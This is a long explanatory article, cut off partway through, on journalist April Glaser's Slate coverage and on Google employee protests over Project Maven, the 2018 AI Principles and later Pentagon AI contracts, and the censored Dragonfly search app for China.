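# April Glaser's reporting on Google employee activism: Project Maven, Dragonfly and the 2018 walkout

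## April Glaser's work and the Google that employees challenged

The journalist April Glaser covered the technology industry for the online magazine Slate in 2018 and 2019 and co-hosted its weekly podcast, If Then. In those two years Google employees repeatedly organized against the company, most prominently in three disputes. They petitioned it to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to find objects in drone video. They objected to Dragonfly, Google's internal name for a censored search app it was developing for China. On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 of them walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Other reporters uncovered the facts behind all three disputes, and Glaser mostly followed up by interviewing people who knew the subject and connecting Google's engineers with other workers in the industry.

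### Career

Glaser worked in advocacy before becoming a journalist. At the Prometheus Radio Project, which helps communities build their own stations, Glaser worked to pass the Local Community Radio Act, which opened unused FM frequencies to local groups. At the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization, Glaser led grassroots outreach for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, according to *April Glaser*, a profile by the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech program. Personal Democracy Forum's *April Glaser*, a speaker biography from Glaser's time at Slate, also lists privacy campaigns, work on public hearings about media ownership, and a role in founding the Library Freedom Project, which brings privacy education to libraries.

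Glaser's first reporting jobs were an editorial fellowship at Wired and a post covering artificial intelligence at Recode, a technology news site. At Slate, Glaser covered labor and workplace culture, online hate groups and technology policy, according to Next TV's *Glaser Joins NBC News’ Tech Investigative Team*, which announced the move to NBC. While working for NBC, Glaser was a 2020 journalist-fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center and studied new approaches to internet policy and online safety, according to the Centre for Investigative Journalism's *April Glaser*. By March 2022 Glaser was the Shorenstein Center's senior internet policy fellow. Since at least October 2024 Glaser has been back in community radio, at KVMR in Nevada County, California. The episodes listed in Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of april glaser* include reports on electricity bills, on how homeless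 people evacuate during a wildfire and, in March 2026, on a thin Sierra snowpack.

### If Then and the written articles

Slate described *If Then* as a show about "technology, society, and power". The hosts usually discussed the week's news, interviewed a guest, and closed by recommending articles. Glaser co-hosted with Will Oremus, also of Slate, until the spring of 2019, and then with a series of guest hosts, including the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan and the data journalism professor Meredith Broussard.

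The guests included both management and labor organizers. In April 2018, Oremus questioned an Amazon vice president responsible for the Alexa voice assistant in Slate's *Alexa, How Do You Really Work?* (2018). On 12 December 2018, Glaser spoke for about 21 minutes with two people organizing Amazon warehouse workers around Minneapolis: Nimo Omar of Awood, a group rooted in the area's East African communities, and William Stolz, who worked in one of the warehouses. Listeners hear more or less all of a guest's account in a conversation that long, and the host's judgment shows mainly in the choice of guest and questions.

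For *The Techlash Has Come to Stanford*, published in Slate on 8 August 2019, Glaser interviewed students and a recruiter about whether computer science graduates still wanted to work for the big technology companies. The article quotes seven people, three of them unnamed, and cites recruitment figures from CNBC. It also mentions that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an early group of dissenting technologists, held its first meeting in a Stanford classroom in 1983. Glaser cautiously concludes that the pipeline from Stanford to Silicon Valley was narrowing "at least a tiny bit".

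### The techlash and the reporter's job

"Techlash" refers to the turn of public opinion against large technology companies in the late 2010s. An editorial in The Economist coined the word in 2013, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Techlash’ grazes Silicon Valley* (2020). In a talk reported by Columbia Journalism Review, Nicholas Thompson, then editor of Wired, dated the start of the backlash itself to the 2016 US elections.

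Coverage of the industry had changed too, and Glaser devoted the 26 June 2019 episode of If Then to the subject. Her guests were Oremus, who had by then left the show; Torie Bosch, editor of Future Tense, the project that co-presented it; and Farhad Manjoo, an opinion writer at The New York Times. On the episode's page, *Why Tech Journalists Took Off Their Rose-Colored Glasses*, Slate wrote that reporters once marveled at new products, but "now tech writers are holding power accountable." This is Slate's description and may not reflect the views of the four speakers.

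Press critics give a similar history. Columbia Journalism Review's *We need a new model for tech journalism* (2018) recalls the standard 1990s story, in which a frustrated employee builds something better in a garage and ends up with a company worth hundreds of millions. Nieman Lab's *The end of the Silicon Valley insider–critic* says older news organizations treated Silicon Valley as a niche until stories like Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data brought more money and full-time reporters to the beat. The change was never complete, and as late as June 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *No Fanboys Need Apply* praised Wired's accountability reporting by contrasting it with "a sea of tech coverage that reads like advertorials".

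This mattered for employee activism because workers with a complaint now had reporters who wanted to hear it, and what those reporters published could affect hiring. A recruiter told Glaser that students could get attractive offers from technology firms that didn't have Facebook's bad headlines. Neel Rao, a Stanford computer science undergraduate, thought students' attitudes probably varied from person to person, but hoped that more of them were considering the morality of where they worked, and that growing coverage of technology scandals was a large part of the reason.

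### Why Google's employees expected a hearing

Google had invited argument from its staff for most of its existence. *Inside Google's Civil War*, a Fortune feature by Beth Kowitt (2019) based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, gives the fullest account. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote in 2004, when the company went public, that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. Anyone could question senior management at TGIF, a weekly all-hands meeting. Employees ran tens of thousands of internal mailing lists and message boards, on everything from engineering to cats, and had an in-house tool for making memes, which they often aimed at executives' decisions. Staff had also circulated petitions on a range of issues before Maven, according to a New York Times article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *'The business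 of war'*.

The motto "Don't be evil" belonged to the same culture. Paul Buchheit, the engineer usually credited with it, told Kowitt that it was a prompt to stop and think about a project, never a black-and-white standard, and that "any arbitrary employee was empowered to ask" whether the project passed. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jonathan Rosenberg told managers in their 2014 book *How Google Works*, "You must make it safe to ask the tough questions." The newsletter Big Technology later quoted that advice to argue that Google had stopped following it.

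Google employees sometimes got policies changed by asking. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer on the teams that keep Google's most critical services running, led an internal effort against the rule that people use their real names on Google Plus, the company's social network. Executives dropped the rule after Fong-Jones persuaded them that it would expose the most vulnerable users to harassment. Engineers from those reliability teams later led much of the organizing. Their job had prepared them for it by requiring them to probe for weaknesses and review failures without blaming anyone.

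But employees' freedom to speak came with two conditions. Glaser described one in a Slate article of 26 August 2019 about working at Google under new limits on speech, two passages of which Arnold (2019) quoted in *Google*. The company encouraged people to be unfiltered on its internal forums, Glaser wrote, "as long as they were harnessing that energy to help Google succeed." The other condition was that employees keep quiet outside the company. Fong-Jones told Kowitt that colleagues would once have treated anyone who spoke to the press without approval "as a pariah".

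That second condition no longer held by the time most employees heard of Maven. In July 2017 an engineer, James Damore, posted a memo arguing that biological differences explained why women were underrepresented in the industry. After Google fired him, sympathizers leaked message-board comments by Fong-Jones and other diversity advocates to right-wing websites. Harassment and violent threats followed, and management failed to stop them despite repeated requests. In October 2017 some of those affected met with Coworker.org, a group that mostly advises low-wage workers, and in January 2018 fifteen current and former employees told their story to Wired. Some of them defended speaking to the press in an internal post, which distinguished between talking about working conditions, which US labor law protects, and leaking product plans, which they still thought was wrong.

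In 2018, when Google had about 80,000 employees, it responded to the fighting on its forums by issuing its first explicit rules for them, 9to5Google reported. By then secrecy was also becoming a grievance. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told a TGIF meeting that Google had always kept some projects confidential, but that in a smaller company an employee "had a higher chance of knowing about it." Google's size partly explains why employees knew less, but it doesn't explain Dragonfly very well. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) called the secrecy around that project "unheard of at Google."

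It is unclear how many employees shared the anger. Google told Kowitt that the activists were a small, vocal group who did not speak for the rest. In the company's annual survey, leaked in February 2019, 74% of respondents still had confidence in Pichai and the management team, down 18 points from the year before.

### Who broke which story

Google's employees learned of Maven from one another. One of them wrote an unsanctioned post about it on an internal platform, and the news spread on a mailing list about a week before *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made it public on Gizmodo. Most of the staff, however, learned of Dragonfly from the press.

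| Date | Event | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2018 | Google's work on Project Maven | Conger and Cameron, Gizmodo |
| April 2018 | The employees' letter against Maven | The New York Times |
| May 2018 | About a dozen resignations over Maven | Gizmodo |
| 7 June 2018 | The AI Principles, Google's rules for its AI work | Google |
| August 2018 | Dragonfly | Ryan Gallagher, The Intercept |
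| October 2018 | A $90 million exit package for Andy Rubin, a former executive | The New York Times |
| 1 November 2018 | The walkout | The organizers |
| February 2019 | The end of forced arbitration, a contract term that makes employees settle disputes privately instead of in court | Google |
| April 2019 | Two walkout organizers' claims of retaliation | Wired |
| 23 August 2019 | New rules on political debate at work | Google |

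Two of these entries are disputed. The Times reported that Google paid Rubin despite an accusation of sexual misconduct that the company found credible, and Rubin said the story contained "numerous inaccuracies". Google denies retaliating against the organizers.

### Where Glaser's work fits

Glaser made none of those disclosures. If Then covered Maven on 16 May 2018, in Slate's *Welcome to the Swamp* (2018), two days after Fortune (2018) relayed Gizmodo's report of the resignations. Maven was one of several news items, and the long interview that week was about AT&T's attempt to buy Time Warner. The show covered Dragonfly better, with Gallagher as a guest on 22 August 2018. But Gallagher had been giving interviews for three weeks by then, and Slate's is ninth in the list in Gallagher's *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (2018), after NPR, CNBC and the BBC. Shows commonly interviewed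 the reporter who had the story, as the public radio program On the Media did with Kate Conger on Maven. These episodes were useful in that they probably brought the disputes to listeners who had missed the original reports.

The focus on labor is more likely to be Glaser's own. In 2018 If Then interviewed Paige Panter of the Tech Workers Coalition, a volunteer network that helps technology workers organize. On 8 May 2019, a week after Google employees held a sit-in over the retaliation claims, the historian Mar Hicks discussed the industry's long aversion to organized labor on the show. Glaser also wrote about labor. Slate's *Recently by April Glaser* lists twenty articles from 9 July to 3 September 2019, including one on how delivery apps handle their couriers' tips and one on Prime Day as an Amazon warehouse worker experiences it.

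Many others also saw a labor story. Nextgov's *A New Kind of Labor Movement in Silicon Valley* (2018) raised the possibility two months before the walkout. The walkout's organizers tied their action to a broader worker struggle in terms "almost unheard-of among affluent tech employees", according to Benton Institute's *Google Workers Reject Silicon Valley Individualism in Walkout*, and Ben Tarnoff made a similar point in the magazine Logic. Glaser did not invent the frame, and the organizers supplied much of it themselves. Her version stands out because it covers the engineers alongside other kinds of workers. The episode with the Minneapolis warehouse organizers, for example, opened with the hosts discussing Pichai's testimony to Congress that week.

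The description of Glaser as an interviewer and explainer fits the Stanford article less well, because it contains original reporting on a source of the employees' leverage. Google and its rivals needed graduates who had other choices. A student group called SLAP (Students for the Liberation of All People) was urging classmates to refuse jobs at companies it considered unethical. It had disrupted a recruiting fair, and it invited Stephanie Parker, a YouTube employee and walkout organizer, to a panel that drew more than 100 people. The evidence that such efforts hurt Google is thin. The only hard number, from CNBC, is for Facebook, where the share of top-school graduates accepting full-time offers fell from 85% to somewhere between 35% and 55%. Six of the seven people quoted are students, and one of them, Amanda Jacquez, would still apply to the big companies except Palantir, which she excludes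 because of its work for immigration agencies.

Glaser's article on speech at Google is more argumentative. It appeared three days after the company issued the new rules, which Morris (2019) covered in *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*. In the second passage that Arnold quoted, Glaser connects two problems that Google treated as separate: the harassment of workers on its internal forums and the harm to users on its public platforms. Glaser argues that both come from a Silicon Valley belief that the internet works best with as little oversight as possible. The events of 2017 give this some support, since Google had run its forums for years without explicit rules and then could not protect people who were attacked there. It is harder to tell from outside the company whether the cause was a belief about oversight or just the difficulty of policing tens of thousands of mailing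 lists.

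## Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

Maven was the earliest of the three disputes and the one in which employees most clearly got something they asked for. On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse, and six days later it published rules against building AI for weapons. It is less clear how much the protest shaped those rules. Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in 2025, and by 2026 its employees were again petitioning against a Pentagon contract, with less success.

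### What Google supplied

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Conger and Cameron reported that its first goal was software that could find and label objects in up to 38 categories, and that the military could use it to track individuals as they came and went. Google told them that its part was a pilot in which it provided interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified footage. A spokesperson said that the software marked images for a person to check and was "for non-offensive uses only."

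The point about free software was the weaker half of this defense. Anyone can download TensorFlow, but as Conger pointed out in an interview with On the Media, Google had also accepted a contract and millions of dollars, and had agreed to provide technical support. Internal documents published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) support Conger's account. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would start testing the software the following June. Google's engineers were working with the military on the user interface, planned "(limited) tracking" of some kinds of objects, and were considering how to handle harder uses that the customer wanted.

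None of the reporting contradicts Google's statement about human review, but the statement covers only who looks at a flagged image. Employees were worried about what the military would do after that review.

Google also played down the money. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was for "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Aileen Black of the defense sales team had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Black added that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept read this as Google's own expected revenue, but Black's wording fits the budget of the entire program at least as well, and Amazon's cloud division already had some of the work. Google was probably more interested in what Maven could lead to. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's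 move to cloud computing, apparently a reference to JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

In the same emails, executives worried about the contract becoming public. Google held it through another company, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases without mutual consent. Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's head scientist, feared stories about Google secretly building AI weapons and urged colleagues to protect the company's "very positive images." Black expected the news to get out eventually and wanted Google to announce it first, but the company never did.

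### From the letter to the decision not to renew

Greene defended Maven at a staff meeting soon after the news spread. In a March interview quoted by Data Center Knowledge, she said Google had won a "tiny piece" of the contract and gave the example of scanning footage for landmines.

Employees responded with a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces their demands that Google cancel the project immediately and "draft, publicize, and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They didn't accept that the Pentagon alone would be answerable for how it used the software, writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

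*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) made the letter public on 4 April, when it had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The count was nearly 4,000 by mid-May and above 4,000 by 1 June, roughly 5% of Google's staff at the time. Most of the people who would ever sign had therefore done so within about five weeks of learning of the project, so the signature count alone doesn't explain why Google gave way in June after holding out in April.

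Meanwhile, about a dozen employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare, and others to executives who seemed less willing to listen than before. One realized that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, and asked, "then why am I still here?" *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that more than 1,000 academics signed their own petition. The leaked emails appeared on 31 May.

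The next day Greene told the cloud division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" once the contract ended in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Three people told Gizmodo that Greene also said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to take on Maven now, according to a passage excerpted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Although the sources are anonymous, her remarks are the best evidence that the protest worked, because she had been the contract's chief defender.

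### The arguments over Maven

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, argued briefly for the project in *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet*, an interview with Harshaw (2018). Scharre said that people tend to equate drones with drone strikes, but that drones spend most of their time watching and collect more imagery than humans can process. Maven used AI to help people make sense of that imagery. Greg Allen, who like Scharre worked with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw another benefit, because he thought nobody at the Defense Department had known how to buy and use AI properly before Maven. Google said that the technology was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work.

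Opponents mostly accepted that a human would look at the flagged images. Conger explained that they feared bringing computers into the process could start a chain of events that ends with a computer deciding whether to kill someone. US military officials said they would not use lethal weapons that operate without human judgment, but Castelino notes that they did not rule out doing so in the future.

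Scharre's answer corrects a common misconception about drones but doesn't resolve this worry. The surveillance he described includes "following people and mapping terrorist networks", which is at least partly a way for a military to find out whom it might strike. Some of the disagreement was unrelated to drones. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) quotes an open letter in which researchers objected to an alliance between companies that hold personal data from people all over the world and the military of a single country. That objection would apply to Maven even if the software never made a mistake.

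### How far the protest shaped the AI Principles

On the day Google released its AI principles, Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company had seen a need for them when it first considered the contract. The order of events gives this limited support. A spokesperson told Gizmodo in early March, a month before the letter became public, that the company was developing "policies and safeguards." But employees had already been arguing about Maven internally for about a week by then. In the September 2017 emails that The Intercept quoted, executives discussed publicity at length but did not discuss ethical rules.

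Greene's account was more apologetic in April. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) cites sources of the news site Defense One, who said that at a staff meeting that week Greene told employees Google was drafting ethical principles, promised to take on no more work like Maven until it had them, and apologized for taking the contract without them. In mid-May employees were still waiting for the document, which managers had promised within a few weeks. By the end of that month a spokesperson was saying that the principles would preclude the use of AI in weaponry.

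The likeliest reading is that some set of principles would have appeared eventually, given how many businesses Google wanted to put AI into. The protest probably explains why they came out in June 2018 and why they mention weapons. But Google chose the wording, and it gave the employees a good deal less than they had asked for:

| The employees' letter, April 2018 | Google's response, June 2018 |
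|---|---|
| Cancel Maven immediately | No renewal, but work continues until March 2019 |
| Draft and publicize a policy | Done on 7 June |
| Enforce it | "Concrete standards", with no named body to apply them |
| Bind Google and its contractors | Covers what Google itself will "design or deploy" |
| Never build "warfare technology" | No weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury |
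| No help with military surveillance | No surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" |
| A permanent rule ("ever") | "A willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time" |

In the same text, Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, and search and rescue. Harshaw mocked the idea that military training has nothing to do with injuring people. The surveillance clause was weak because international norms on espionage and even drone surveillance are in dispute, as Peter Asaro, who organized a letter from academics against Maven, pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, found it unclear which weapons the phrase "principal purpose"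 covered.

The principles probably would not have ruled out Maven. Google had always said its software was for non-offensive uses, so by its own account the principal purpose was not to injure people. Google also kept working on the contract for another nine months, and Greene promised to finish it in a way "consistent with our AI principles."

As the contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Employees protesting Dragonfly had demanded an ethics review structure in August 2018, and by the time of the email Google had built several review programs, which gave the principles some means of enforcement after their publication.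 But the reviewers worked for Google, and in this case they let the company keep a smaller part in the project that the letter had asked it to cancel.

### The Tech Workers Coalition on If Then

If Then returned to employee protest on 27 June 2018, almost three weeks after Google published the principles. Glaser and Oremus interviewed Paige Panter, a Silicon Valley product manager and a volunteer with the Tech Workers Coalition, which had been active since 2014. They discussed how the wave of activism had started and what might come next. Slate's notes for the episode, *Tech Workers Fight Back*, describe the coalition as lately "a kind of communications hub" for workers who want to make demands of their employers. The notes name no particular company or contract.

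In April the coalition started a petition asking Google to abandon Maven and asking other large firms, including IBM and Amazon, to refuse work for the Defense Department. By the summer, workers at Microsoft and Salesforce had petitioned against contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Amazon workers wanted their company to stop marketing face recognition to police. The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift* describes these campaigns as "spawned" by the Google revolt. That may be too strong, because each group was objecting to its own employer's contracts, but Google's workers had just shown that a petition could succeed. Conger noted that Amazon's face recognition product, like Maven, sorted through large amounts of video very quickly, and the people in it might be residents of American cities.

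Panter was a useful guest because an organizer from an industry-wide network was better placed than a Google engineer to discuss whether the tactic would spread, though an engineer could have said more about Maven. The episode's recommended articles included a San Francisco Chronicle report on Silicon Valley bus drivers who slept in parking lots.

### The warning about recruits

The letter also predicted that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent." Of all Glaser's work, the report from Stanford published 16 months later comes closest to testing this prediction.

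The article opens at Palantir, a data-analytics company about 15 minutes' walk from campus. Members of the student group SLAP had hung a banner from a parking garage across the street to protest software that ICE used in arresting relatives of migrant children. SLAP also campaigned at a career fair where, by Glaser's account, companies like Google, Facebook and Amazon paid more than $20,000 for a table. At the Salesforce table, its members handed out flyers urging students to work elsewhere "if at all possible," until staff called the sheriff to escort them out. A milder group, CS+Social Good, helped students find paid internships at nonprofits and worked with the university to create courses such as "A.I. for Social Good." More than 1,000 students had attended its events or enrolled in the classes it helped design.

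Glaser's interviews are good evidence of a change in mood. Belce Dogru, a co-leader of CS+Social Good, remembered students being excited to work at Facebook when Dogru was a freshman. Now, Dogru said, a new recruit asked about the data breach would answer, "I try not to think about it." Janna Huang, a graduate student and teaching assistant, sensed momentum but thought it was too early to say the tide was turning.

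*The Techlash Has Come to Stanford* is a weak test of the letter's prediction, though. Slate's subheading names Google among the companies that students were no longer sure about, but the article never mentions Maven, and the complaints are mostly about immigration contracts and Facebook's handling of data. The fall in accepted job offers concerns only Facebook, which disputed the figures. The recruiter's explanation might even mean that Google benefited, since it could easily have been one of the firms that graduates chose over Facebook. The interviews do show that a good number of Stanford's computer science students considered a company's conduct when thinking about where to work. Apart from the dozen or so employees who resigned, it is unknown whether Google lost anyone over Maven.

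### The pledges since 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledges on weapons, surveillance and technologies likely to cause overall harm, and added a note above the 2018 post saying that it had updated the principles (Pillai, 2025, *Talk Is Easy*). Pillai saw a commercial motive and called the original promises virtue-signalling that had cost the company nothing. The motive is plausible, but the promises did cost something in 2018. Google gave up any follow-on to a program that its sales team expected to grow to $250 million a year, and for a time it was wary of other defense projects.

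Maven continued without Google's image-recognition work. The Pentagon had reportedly used Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017. Air Force analysts were not due to start testing Google's software until June 2018, so the version in use that winter probably contained little of Google's work. Fortune now describes Maven as having analyzed drone footage "as part of targeting workflows", which is close to what the 2018 signatories feared.

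Google meanwhile returned to military work on a larger scale. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied its Gemini AI models to 3 million of the department's personnel, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In April 2026, while Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks, employees wrote to Pichai again, asking him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number of signatures at more than 600, including over 20 from directors and vice presidents. The employees' concerns included lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, Quartz (2026) reported. They also made a new argument, that Google can't see how its models are used on a classified network cut off from the internet. In 2018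 Google had been able to say that the footage was unclassified and that it knew what its software was for.

Google signed within days. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the terms allow "any lawful purpose." The agreement includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful." According to one DeepMind researcher, the letter had about 1,000 signatures by 4 May, about a quarter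 of the number in 2018.

Several things had changed since Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over that project, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and that Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists where they once organized. Tech Policy Press notes that Google also fired employees in 2024 who protested its work with Israel. The DeepMind researcher said many staff had not heard about the Gemini contract or even the letter, because management never announced the deal internally. Google also faced competition from OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defense contractors to stop using its products. Turning the Pentagon down had mainly meant giving up revenue in 2018, but by 2026 it also risked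 government retaliation.

In May 2026, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognize two unions, which would cover about 1,000 people. They wanted Google to restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the request. Google replied that the request was at a very early stage and that DeepMind's employees as a whole had not voted on it.

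## Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China

Two months after Google published its AI Principles, most of its employees learned from the press that the company was building a censored search engine for China. Google had run one there from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew, citing the government's limits on speech and its hacking of Gmail accounts. The protest against Dragonfly drew fewer signatures than the one against Maven, and Google took most of a year to say plainly that the project was over. Employees had a lot to do with ending the project, but whoever leaked it and the privacy staff who objected to its data probably hurt it more than the people who signed letters.

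### What the app would have blocked and recorded

Ryan Gallagher revealed the project in The Intercept on 1 August 2018. Google's programmers had built an Android app and shown it to Chinese officials. For an ordinary search, the app would remove sites blocked by the Great Firewall, China's national filter, from the first page of results. The blocked sites included Wikipedia and the BBC. Users would see a notice that "some results may have been removed due to statutory requirements." For blacklisted searches, the app would return no results. The blacklist contained thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights," "student protest" and "Nobel Prize," and it also applied to image search, spell check and suggested searches.

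Engineers used 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to work out which sites to remove. The site sent its visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's leading search engine, but Google apparently recorded them first. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), engineers took sample queries from 265.com, looked at the sites Google would return for them, and used a tool called BeaconTower to check which of those sites the Great Firewall blocked.

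The app would also have linked people's searches to their phone numbers and tracked their location. It would have relied on a Chinese partner company with data centers probably in Beijing or Shanghai, where the security agencies could easily access the records. Someone who searched for a banned subject might therefore have seen no results but still left a record of the search.

### Secrecy inside Google

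Gallagher reported that about 300 of Google's 88,000 employees worked on Dragonfly. Managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project, and executives often avoided taking notes at high-level meetings.

Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer assigned to write the privacy review in 2017, gave The Intercept the most detailed account. According to Zunger, when Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, heard what the reviewers planned to check, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Three other people who worked on Dragonfly supported Zunger's account of Beaumont's attitude. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept. The finished report warned that in China it would be difficult or impossible for Google to fight government requests in court, or even to tell users how it might use their data. Zunger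 meant to present the report to Pichai, but the meeting took place in June 2017 without anyone notifying him. Google's leaders could therefore have heard the main human rights objections a year before the public did, and they continued the project.

Glaser interviewed Gallagher for *Google’s Secret Censorship Project* (2018), the 22 August episode of Slate's If Then. According to Slate's notes for the interview, the vast majority of employees had not known about Dragonfly and "many Googlers are livid." The notes focus on Google's workforce as much as on Chinese censorship, which fits Glaser's interest in labor. Gallagher was also about the best guest available, because Google was saying very little. On 9 August he had published twelve questions for the company in *Google China Censored Search Coverage*, where he wrote that even the spy agencies NSA and GCHQ had been more responsive to him.

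According to the notes, Google co-founder Sergey Brin was also reportedly among those who had not known about Dragonfly. He had told employees so at a meeting that month. A week before the interview, Gallagher had doubted this, writing that Brin "would surely have been briefed" as a director and that the project had the same name as Brin's yacht. Gallagher's later reporting made the claim more believable. One person on the project guessed that Brin knew "very little," because Beaumont had worked hard to keep him uninformed.

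### The August letter

By 16 August more than 1,400 employees had signed an internal letter, some of whose organizers had also led the protest against Maven. The text appears in full in BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine*. Unlike the Maven letter, it did not ask Google to cancel anything. It made four demands:

- an ethics review structure that included rank-and-file employees
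- ombudspeople, with employees having a real say in who they were
- enough transparency for people to make an ethical choice about what they worked on
- published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and a cloud project called Airgap GCP

Two employees explained the reasoning in the email they circulated with the letter. Fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole," they wrote, and it assumed that employees knew about each project.

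The letter said Google had gone ahead with Dragonfly "even with the AI Principles in place," and that this showed the principles alone were not enough. The email went further and said Dragonfly violated the principles, which ruled out technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." Gallagher argued that this covered Dragonfly, because Google's search uses AI and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information. He was probably right about the spirit of the rule. But the word "purpose" left Google a loophole, as it had with Maven, because the company could say a search engine's purpose is to help people find things. The letter's complaint about secrecy was harder to answer, because employees can't hold a project to principles if they have never heard of it.

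Pichai told staff that same day that Dragonfly had been "in an exploration stage for quite a while now" and promised to be transparent once Google was closer to a plan, according to The Intercept (2018). This was hard to reconcile with what Ben Gomes, the head of search, had told the Dragonfly team on 18 July. He said they had to be prepared for "when the opening happens" in China, according to a transcript obtained by The Intercept (2018). The team was aiming to launch between January and April 2019.

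### Jack Poulson's resignation

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, decided in mid-August to leave Google. He worked on how the company handled searches from different countries, so Dragonfly could have used his work without his knowledge. Colleagues urged him to wait because Google might still change its mind. Poulson told The Intercept (2018) that he would have no chance of changing the decision once Google had decided to launch, "whereas if I resign beforehand, then there's some chance of impact." His resignation letter also warned that other governments would point to China when they made their own security demands.

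Poulson believed that about five people had quit over Dragonfly. An internal list named seven who had left over a lack of transparency, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company’s secretive China search project*. Google could easily replace that many people, and Poulson was surprised at "how little solidarity there is on this." His departure probably mattered more for the publicity, because he could now criticize the project under his own name. In September he wrote to US senators about it. He later founded the nonprofit Tech Inquiry, according to AIWI's *Jack Poulson*, a case study of his protest.

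### The letter of 27 November

On 27 November, as Amnesty International staged protests against Dragonfly, a group of Google employees published a second letter on Medium, demanding that Google cancel the project. "Our opposition to Dragonfly is not about China," they wrote. They objected to technology that helps the powerful oppress the vulnerable anywhere, and they expected Google to find it harder to refuse other countries once it had given in to China.

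The letter began with about ten signatures and had 171 by two o'clock that afternoon, Gizmodo reported. It had 407 a day later, according to *Over 400 Google employees sign letter opposing censored Chinese search app* (Robertson, 2018), and close to 700 by the end of the following week, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2018). Columbia Journalism Review also reported that the signers promised to resign if Google did not drop the project, but the letter contains no such promise.

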